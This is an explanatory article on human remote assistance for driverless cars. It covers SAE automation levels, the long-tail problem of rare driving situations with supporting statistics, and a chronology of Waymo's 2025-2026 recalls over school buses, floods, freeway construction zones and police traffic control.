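# Human help for self-driving cars: edge cases, remote assistance and the limits of autonomy

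## What does it mean to have a human in the loop of a driverless car?

A driverless car uses sensors and software to do all the driving, with nobody at the wheel. Companies run such cars as taxis (robotaxis) on public roads in several American cities, and some run driverless trucks. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question over a wireless network to a worker in a distant office, who looks at the car's camera images and replies. Engineers call a situation an edge case if the system's training and testing covered it thinly or not at all, whether or not a person would find it strange. They also use the term "human in the loop", where the loop is the cycle of sensing, planning and moving that a vehicle repeats many times a second.

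One such exchange took place in Austin, Texas, shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was approaching a school bus that had stopped on the opposite side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for those signals. The Jaguar stopped and sent a prompt to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody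 crashed.

The worker in Novi was not touching any steering control. The industry, its regulators and its critics have not fully settled the definitions that determine whether that person was helping the car or, in some sense, driving it.

### The car and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an engineers' association, last revised in 2021. In the standard, the "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, noticing what is on the road and responding to it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform that entire task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A car can therefore leave its ODD while staying on the same road, for example when fog sets in.

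J3016 also grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of the levels matter here, and they differ in what the person must do. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes. A Level 3 system is an ADS and does all of the driving within its ODD. The person may look away, but must take the wheel when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails or the car reaches the edge of its ODD, the ADS itself must stop the vehicle. Waymo describes its system as Level 4.

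The standard's term for that stop is "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term "safe condition" because a stationary car can still expose people to more risk than society accepts.

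In principle, a Level 4 car doesn't need a human to keep it safe, though it may well need one to get it moving again. The Austin case doesn't fit this division well, because the car had already stopped, as the law required, and the violation came after a human helped it.

### Who drives and who watches

People can help an automated driving system (ADS) in several ways. A safety driver sits in the vehicle, monitors the ADS and can take over. Developers use safety drivers mainly during testing. Human help from a distance is called remote operation, or teleoperation, and its forms differ in who drives and who watches the road.

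| Form | Where the person is | Who drives | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the vehicle | The ADS, until the person takes over | The ADS and the person, all the time |
| Remote monitoring | At a distance | The ADS | The ADS; the person follows data or video from the car |
| Remote assistance | At a distance | The ADS | The ADS; the person looks when a request comes in or a problem shows |
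| Remote driving | At a distance | The person | The person, all the time |

J3016 defines two ways for a distant human to be in the loop. In remote assistance, the human gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself, so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, the human performs some or all of the driving task in real time, which includes braking, steering and accelerating.

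Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described the first of these roles to US Senator Edward Markey, who had written to seven companies about their remote workers. Its specialists give a truck context about things like an unusual road closure, much as a dispatcher does for a human trucker, but they cannot steer or brake it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the role to phoning a friend. A car that encounters oddly arranged traffic cones might request help identifying which lane they are meant to close, and it keeps using its own sensors while it waits for the answer.

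Waymo's practice is somewhat broader than the J3016 wording, which describes help for an ADS that cannot manage. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a human answers. A car that requests help is therefore not necessarily stuck, which matters when using the number of requests to measure autonomy.

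Companies also differ in how closely their remote staff watch the cars. Waymo says its agents do not watch any car between requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request reaches them. By that definition, a person is in the loop only while a request is pending, but someone who watches a fleet and can raise an alarm might reasonably count too.

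### Where assisting ends and driving begins

Research papers are no more consistent than companies in their terms for remote operation. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), from German research institutes, universities and suppliers, found that writers use one term for different jobs and different terms for the same job. A United Nations discussion paper, for example, includes remote driving in "remote management", while an academic survey limits the term to work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching cars and talking to passengers. J3016 leaves out the word "teleoperation" because it is not defined consistently.

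Their proposed remedy is to look at where the worker's input enters the vehicle's software, regardless of the worker's title or equipment. They divide that software into three stages. "Sense" turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and a forecast of how other road users will move. "Plan" picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. "Act" turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. If the vehicle uses the human's input only in Sense or Plan, the human is assisting and the ADS is still driving. If the input goes directly to Act, the human is driving.

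A remote worker who tells the car which lane the cones close is helping with Sense, and one who suggests a path around them is helping with Plan. Even a steering wheel on the worker's desk does not prove that the worker is driving. Suppose a car has stopped at a dark patch that may be an obstacle or a shadow. The worker could turn the wheel or hold it straight, and if the software treated this only as an opinion about the patch, the worker would still be giving assistance.

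German law fits the scheme fairly well. Since 2021 it has provided for a "technical supervisor" of Level 4 vehicles, who may approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest a different one. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger someone, so the supervisor counts as a remote assistant. Germany has allowed remote driving only since December 2025, under a separate ordinance with a five-year term.

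Shi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the scheme, though. An assistant may tell the car that an area is clear to drive on although the car has detected an object there. The car may then disregard the object, and it is now outside its ODD, where it cannot reliably avoid collisions. The assistant then has to monitor the car continuously, they write. The ADS still steers, but much of the monitoring, which is half of what a driver does, has passed to the assistant.

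Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that with current systems, any remote help that involves the vehicle's motion probably ought to count as driving. His example is a Waymo in San Francisco whose remote assistant told it that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a vehicle with the right of way, but no one was seriously injured. We would normally say that whoever decides to cross on red is the driver. Koopman considers a person whose input can directly cause a crash to be a driver in practice, whatever the company calls the job.

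Taken literally, this would also make a driver of a passenger whose "all clear" at a junction leads to a crash. We still consider the person at the wheel the driver, because we expect that person to look. But the same comparison also weakens the companies' case, which rests on the ADS looking for itself and rejecting bad advice. In Austin, the car went ahead although the stop arms were still out. The software-stage test shows clearly how a system works, but it is much less useful for answering Koopman's question of whose judgement decided the outcome.

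Some arrangements fall near the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. Tesla says in its letter that its remote operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving under both J3016 and the German proposal. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Whether it counts as advice or as very slow driving would depend on what the on-board software does with the prompt. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that it has no "Remote Assistance Operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Its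 agents approve the car's plans or suggest other paths, which is still remote assistance as J3016 defines it.

### How the person left the car

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan called NavLab 5. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), the van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. A video program found the middle of the lane from markings, road edges and even ruts. The researchers had to take the wheel because of fresh asphalt without markings, low sun and shadows. The mileage slightly overstates the van's autonomy because it counts only steering. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

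In January 2017 Nissan announced Seamless Autonomous Mobility, a system built on NASA technology that lets a human help a driverless car remotely. WardsAuto (2017) described how it was meant to work when a car meets a police officer directing traffic by hand at an accident. A "mobility manager" in a command centre would study the car's images and draw a virtual lane for it to follow. Nissan's *Seamless Autonomous Mobility* describes the aim as using human intelligence more strategically rather than removing it.

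Start-ups offered more direct control. In January 2018 an engineer at Phantom Auto in Mountain View, California, drove a car through Las Vegas traffic from more than 500 miles away, with a reporter from IEEE Spectrum (2018) on board. Fortune (2018) partly linked the growing interest in the company to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car that March.

Companies phased out safety drivers gradually. Insurance Journal's *Driving in Georgia While Sitting in California; Remote Control Beats Autonomy* (2019) reported in April 2019 that robotaxi fleets rarely ran without them, and that Waymo's small service near Phoenix usually had one aboard as well as remote monitors. That November, SAE International's *Far and Away* (2019) described a shuttle at Texas A&M University as one of the first on public streets to replace its safety driver with a remote operator. By May 2024, Waymo reported driving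 tens of thousands of miles a day across four cities with only riders in the car.

The change has not reached every company. Motional's cars typically still had a person supervising on board in early 2026, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. All seven companies that Markey questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) confirmed that people help their vehicles remotely. The report describes this as largely unknown to the public, which may be true, but the companies had not really hidden it. Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance openly since 2019, and Nuro wrote in its letter that such staff are standard in the deployment of autonomous vehicles.

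## Can a self-driving system be trained for everything it will meet?

Many safety engineers expect driverless cars to keep needing remote staff, mainly because roads produce so many kinds of rare situations. No developer can collect examples of all of them, or even think of them all, before the cars go into service. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that repeatedly driving a car until it fails and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe.

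1. A driving system is reliable only in the kinds of situation that its training and testing covered well enough.
2. Rare situations on open roads have a heavy tail. Each kind is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a fleet keeps running into new ones.
3. More driving and more simulation shrink the set of uncovered situations too slowly to get rid of it.
4. Some of the uncovered situations are dangerous, and others leave the car stuck.
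5. People can usually find a way through a situation they have never met before.

Conclusion: a driverless fleet on open roads will go on needing help from people.

In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says the practical question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases, rather than all of them, for us to accept the remaining risk. The answer depends on quantities that are mostly poorly known.

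### What counts as an edge case

Koopman judges a scene by whether the system's training data included it. When a video of a robotaxi's mistake circulates, people tend to argue about how unusual the scene was, which he thinks is the wrong test because a sight familiar to every local driver can still be missing from the data. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain and no construction zones.

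He pictures the training data as points on a chart, with dry days in one cluster and wet days in another. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between them, and the system may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so the system has nothing to extrapolate from. Engineers call both cases out-of-distribution and usually respond by collecting the missing data.

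Some rare situations belong to the distribution that the training data is drawn from, and are missing from the data only because the sample is too small. For example, spilled oil or sand occasionally makes dry tarmac slippery. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the buyer will almost certainly not see the outcome that matters most.

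The trickiest edge cases are new combinations of familiar objects. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The number of combinations also grows quickly, since a hundred familiar objects make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Most of these make no difference to how a car should drive, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

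*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) uses the term "corner case" for a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. A corner case is an edge case only if the combination is rare and affects the system in some new way that needs design work. Even a light haze that no human driver would find unusual can be an edge case if it makes the car's perception fail.

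Under the 2026 definition, as Koopman accepts, any mistake by the car that wasn't caused by a defective part counts as proof that it met something under-represented in its training. Edge cases then explain every such mistake by definition, so a list of robotaxi mistakes is not independent evidence for the argument. Better evidence would be how often new kinds of mistake occur, and how quickly that rate falls as a fleet drives more.

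### Known and unknown hazards

Engineers also sort situations by what the developers know about them. This method comes from ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as broken hardware and software bugs. ISO 21448 covers cars that do something dangerous without any such fault, because their specification left something out or their sensors and algorithms are not good enough. In the standard, a feature of a scene that exposes such a weakness is a "triggering condition". The standard also covers remote assistance wherever it can lead to a hazard.

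Two questions, whether a scenario is hazardous and whether the developers know of it, give four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1: scenes the system handles, such as a clear road by day | Area 2: weaknesses on the developers' list, such as a camera that low sun can blind |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4: scenes nobody thought of that the system would handle anyway | Area 3: the unknown unknowns |

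The software company itemis describes the work under the standard as shrinking the two hazardous areas. Developers can reduce known hazards by improving the system, tightening its specification or restricting where the car operates. They first have to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and successfully fixing it moves it to Area 1. The scenarios still in Area 3 are unknown by definition, so developers can only estimate the risk they pose. ISO devotes a separate clause to that estimate.

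Developers anticipate many edge cases. The stopped school bus in Austin belonged in Area 2, because the car's software already included a question for remote assistants about that situation. Remote assistants therefore spend some of their time on problems that developers foresaw. An unknown unknown may never reach them, since the car requests help only if its software detects a problem.

### How fast the unseen part shrinks

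A little probability theory shows why the shape of the tail matters so much. Suppose that rare situations come in distinct types, and that type *i* turns up on any given mile with a small probability pᵢ. After n miles, the chance that this type has never turned up is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that the next mile brings a type nobody has met is then the sum over all types:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The same formula gives the chance that the next event is of an unseen type, if one counts events instead of miles.

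If there were 1,000 types of event, and each occurred on average once in a million miles, a car would at first meet an unseen type about every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles, each type would have occurred ten times on average, and the chance that a particular type had not yet appeared would be about 1 in 22,000. The car would then meet an unseen type about once every 22 million miles. Another 10 million miles of driving would reduce that to about once every 485 billion miles. Under these assumptions, developers could nearly eliminate unseen types just by driving more.

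A second imagined world has infinitely many types of event, ranked from common to rare, and the probability of each type falls with the square of its rank. After n miles, developers have mostly met the types that occur more often than once in n miles. The combined probability of the remaining types falls as n^(−0.5), or one over the square root of the mileage. Four times the data therefore only halves the rate of unseen events, and a tenfold cut takes a hundred times the data. Cutting the rate by a factor of 22,000, as 10 million miles did in the first world, takes nearly 500 million times the data.

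Machine learning theorists use much the same picture. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats learning as a boundary that advances through a ranking of patterns from common to rare, with those beyond it still unlearned. In *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data*, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied data built from rules whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent a. They found that a network's classification error falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples raised to the power a/(1 + a), which gives the square-root rule when a is 1.

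A developer can't tell from the initial rate of surprises how far testing and fixes will reduce it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cases that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles and get a billion miles of testing. If 100 types of surprise produce that rate, each turns up about ten times during the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. If 100,000 types produce it, the test uncovers about 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

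A developer can tell these cases apart by counting the types that have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides that count by n. This works because the expected count, divided by n, is almost exactly the sum above. With 100 types, there would probably be none that had turned up only once, so the estimate is about zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 or so surprises would be of types seen only once, and 990 in a billion miles is one unseen event per 1.01 million miles.

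So robotaxi companies could measure at least part of the tail from their logs, but no count of this kind seems to have been published. That is a serious gap in the argument. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) comes closest to a measurement. It fits one power-law formula to the behaviour of human-driven and automated vehicles, including rare dangerous behaviour, and simulations based on that fit give crash rates consistent with real statistics. But the formula describes how extreme behaviour gets and doesn't show how many kinds of situation there are.

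The argument may not require as long a tail as its defenders suppose. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that fixing problems one at a time cannot deal with a long tail, and uses a self-driving project as an example. A reply argues instead for an explanation without a power law: when people demand very high reliability and a product operates at a large scale, even a low failure rate means many failures. Even a fairly short tail would then cause trouble until developers had worked through it.

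### Learning takes more than one sighting

The formula treats a type as dealt with once it has appeared. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye (2026), argues that this is too optimistic. A driver often has several acceptable choices, but the training data records only the one taken. Common scenes therefore keep adjusting the network in random directions, even after it has learned them as well as it can, and these adjustments drown out what it could learn from rare scenes.

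In their model, the useful signal about a rare type grows with pT, where p is its probability and T is the number of training steps, while the noise grows with the square root of T. The signal exceeds the noise only when T is at least of the order of 1/p², so a type that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. With the tail used above, where probability falls as the inverse square of the rank, error falls as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times the data. With a heavier tail (an exponent of 1.25 instead of 2), halving the error takes about a thousand times the data.

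The derivation is for a very small network and artificial data, and Mobileye sells driving systems built on a different approach from the one it criticises. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also rely on scaling laws from language models, which describe errors in predicting text, not a car's rate of dangerous mistakes. The exact exponents probably shouldn't be applied to a real fleet, but the mechanism, in which routine scenes swamp rare ones, is plausible enough.

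### More cars, more surprises

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets one novel event per 100,000 miles, or 40 a week. The company then expands the fleet tenfold and halves the rate through better training. The fleet now drives 40 million miles a week and meets one novel event per 200,000 miles, or 200 a week. Each passenger is better off, since a given trip is half as likely to run into something new, but the company has five times as many novel events to handle and the public has more chances to film one.

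To get back to 40 a week, the company would need to cut the original rate tenfold, which under the square-root rule requires a hundred times the accumulated mileage. If the fleet had driven 200 million miles when it expanded, it would need a total of 20 billion, which would take about nine and a half years at 40 million miles a week. These figures are only illustrative, and if the list of types were short, the number would fall steeply much sooner.

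The calculation also assumes that novel events arrive independently, and they often don't. Koopman, Kane and Black mention blizzards, the change to daylight saving time and Halloween costumes, any of which can confront many cars at once. The journalist Junko Yoshida describes a power cut in December 2025 that stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis and disrupted traffic across a city. Yoshida notes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Waymo had already claimed 100 million driverless miles by July of that year.

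### What driving can prove

If developers can't list what is left in the tail, they might hope to show by driving that whatever is left does little harm. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much driving that would take. Let F be the chance of a fatality on any given mile. The tester needs so many clean miles that a car no better than a human would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them. That number is

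n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Given that rate, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The test takes more miles if the car has a fatal crash, or if it must be shown to be safer than human drivers rather than just no worse. In a similar calculation with slightly different figures, Koopman, Kane and Black got 255 million miles if nobody dies, 403 million if there is one fatal crash and 535 million if there are two. Showing that a car's fatality rate is 20% better than the human rate takes about 11 billion miles on Kalra and Paddock's figures. Two pairs of researchers had described the same difficulty for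 life-critical software in 1993.

More common harms are easier to test. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 65 million miles are enough to show a 20% improvement in reported crashes, and Waymo had passed that mileage by July 2025. A large fleet can therefore gather good evidence about everyday collisions while the rarest and deadliest events remain almost untested. But developers keep changing the software, and Koopman, Kane and Black consider it generally inappropriate to count miles driven before the last change that affects safety. A fleet's record also reflects the software and its remote assistants together, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

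This result means that a company would have a hard time showing from mileage alone that no dangerous gaps remain. It gives no reason to think that such gaps do remain, and a car might well be safe long before anyone can demonstrate it.

### Handling what the system never saw

The first step of the argument, that a system is reliable only where its training covered the situation well, is too strong, because learning systems generalise. A car that has learned from many thousands of pedestrians will usually brake for one in a costume it has never encountered. The rate at which a car fails is therefore not the same as the rate at which it meets unseen types of situation, and may be far lower.

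What counts as a "type" also depends on the software. A sofa and a mattress are one type if the software treats every large object in the lane alike, but two if it needs examples of each. Better generalisation merges types, so a tail that is heavy for one system could be much lighter for another. Koopman grants that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, might handle more of the rare cases in the tail, but he doubts that they will make the cars acceptably safe on their own any time soon.

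There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical examples, and that a learner may have to memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. If so, a driving system cannot rely on general rules alone. The theory predates today's models, though, and tests are needed to find out how much they can infer about a road scene they have never encountered. The worker holding the stop sign would be a fair test, since a system could recognise every object there and still misread the instruction.

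### Making rare cases to order

Simulation can put a fallen motorcyclist in front of a car thousands of times, at noon, at night and in the rain, so developers don't have to wait for one to appear in a road test. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "Only tests things you have thought of!" In the terms of ISO 21448, simulation is very good for working through known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) but much weaker at finding unknown ones (Area 3).

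Koopman, Kane and Black add that simulation doesn't reduce the amount of observation needed to discover rare events, though much of that observation can come from ordinary cars with human drivers. But people avoid certain situations without thinking about it, for example by slowing down before a tight bend, so recordings of their driving may contain few examples of what happens to a car that doesn't slow down.

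The most developed reply is that software can now help diagnose failures and find similar cases. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor, a Mobileye tool built around a model that describes images in words. Meteor examines a failure of the driving system and proposes a cause, for instance that the system overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, with queries such as "Torso visible, no legs", and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, the scenes are added to the training data. If there is too little real footage, a generative model produces more. Training then focuses on whichever named scenario the system handles worst, rather than on average performance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail of rare situations is huge but "enumerable".

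This weakens the claim that more data must always bring little improvement. A single sighting can become thousands of training examples, which directly addresses the problem of routine scenes swamping rare ones. But Meteor starts from failures on data Mobileye already has, so it can't target a type of case that has never appeared there unless a generated variation happens to produce it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no figures for how much the method reduces failures. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations of familiar things but bets that it won't be enough. He also notes that retraining on a known problem does not always work, and Waymo's school-bus recall suggests the same.

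### New, dangerous or merely awkward

Most new things on a road are harmless. An ice cream van in January may be absent from the training data, but the car can still pass it like any other van. A count of novel events therefore overstates the danger, possibly by a lot. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of these events is dangerous. If it were one in a hundred of the 200 weekly events in the example above, the company would face two dangerous events a week. If it were one in ten thousand, the company would face about one a year.

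Average scores are also a poor guide to safety because they can hide rare dangers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing the traffic. If this scene has a tiny probability p, it adds only an amount on the order of p to the average error that training tries to reduce, so training does little to correct how the system handles it. The car could fail every time it met this scene and still have a respectable average distance between failures.

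### People meet new things too

Human drivers run into situations they have never seen, and nobody trains them for every kind. Koopman recalls slowing down because something looked odd about a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see, and driving between the dog and the person would have snagged the leash. He only needed to notice that the scene was odd and give himself time, not to have seen it before.

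How well people handle unfamiliar situations is the least examined part of the argument, at least when they are helping from hundreds of miles away. The story shows what software would need to match, but the person in it was at the wheel. A remote assistant joins late and sees the scene through cameras, and the one in Novi misjudged a school bus.

Human drivers can't handle everything, so perhaps self-driving cars shouldn't have to either. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional committee that it seemed sensible to allow automated vehicles once they were judged safer than the average human driver, since more people would die while waiting for near perfection. By that standard, a heavy tail of rare situations need not keep the cars off the road. A robotaxi could do worse than people in strange situations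 and still be safer overall because it is never drunk or tired.

But safer driving would not by itself end the need for help. A human driver who stops for something baffling is there to work out how to get going again, while an empty car has to wait until the situation clears or someone else sorts it out.

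## What do the failures of 2025 and 2026 show about edge cases?

Waymo's record is the best available test of the argument from rare situations, partly because federal law requires a company that finds a safety defect to report it, even if it has already fixed the problem. The reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so a recall usually means new software, and the cars often stay in service.

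NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a typical case from May 2025. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. The company had updated every affected car months before it filed the recall. Its later recalls concern other problems, so this fix may well have worked, but some of the later fixes did not.

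### Stopped school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar on the front bumper that keeps children from walking too close to the bus. Children were getting off, according to School Bus Fleet.

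Waymo explained the cause of such incidents that December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

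The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped for a signalling bus over keeping out of its way. The company told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

By then the Austin school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so. School Bus Fleet reported that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district. Some of those cars may still have had the old software. But the incident of 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer,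 came well after the update and apparently had a different cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

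Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year has passed since then. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus. The months without citations include the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records it and issues a ticket. But the first fix did not stop the violations, and NHTSA is still looking for the causes of the later ones.

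### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas.

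Koopman gives a flooded road as one example of an out-of-distribution scene, but the San Antonio car detected the water and then made the wrong decision about what to do next.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could run, using weather controls and map changes. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles and told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. In J3016's terms, Waymo had narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), which reduces how often a car encounters a flood but doesn't make it better at handling one. The restrictions seem not to have been enough. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

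### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the area around San Francisco, according to CBS News. In Phoenix, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to help the fleet recognise closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

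The company paused freeway service again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride that May, the car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it.

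Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It was also meant to improve the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two that drew most attention to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, known as a traffic break. The car briefly used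 the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 6 November Waymo made a change intended to keep its cars away from closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents had followed corrective action for similar ones in May. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all five operating areas where they had been available, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all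 US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall that apparently covers its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while the company worked on a better one. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving is back to using safety drivers for now.

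Twelve of the thirteen incursions that spring happened on two days, which suggests they were not the "largely isolated incidents" Waymo called them. Cars running the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, so several can make the same mistake at one set of cones in a night. This is another reason not to treat a fleet's failures as independent.

### Officers directing traffic by hand

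Waymo's second recall, filed on 19 November, concerned police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic at junctions. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

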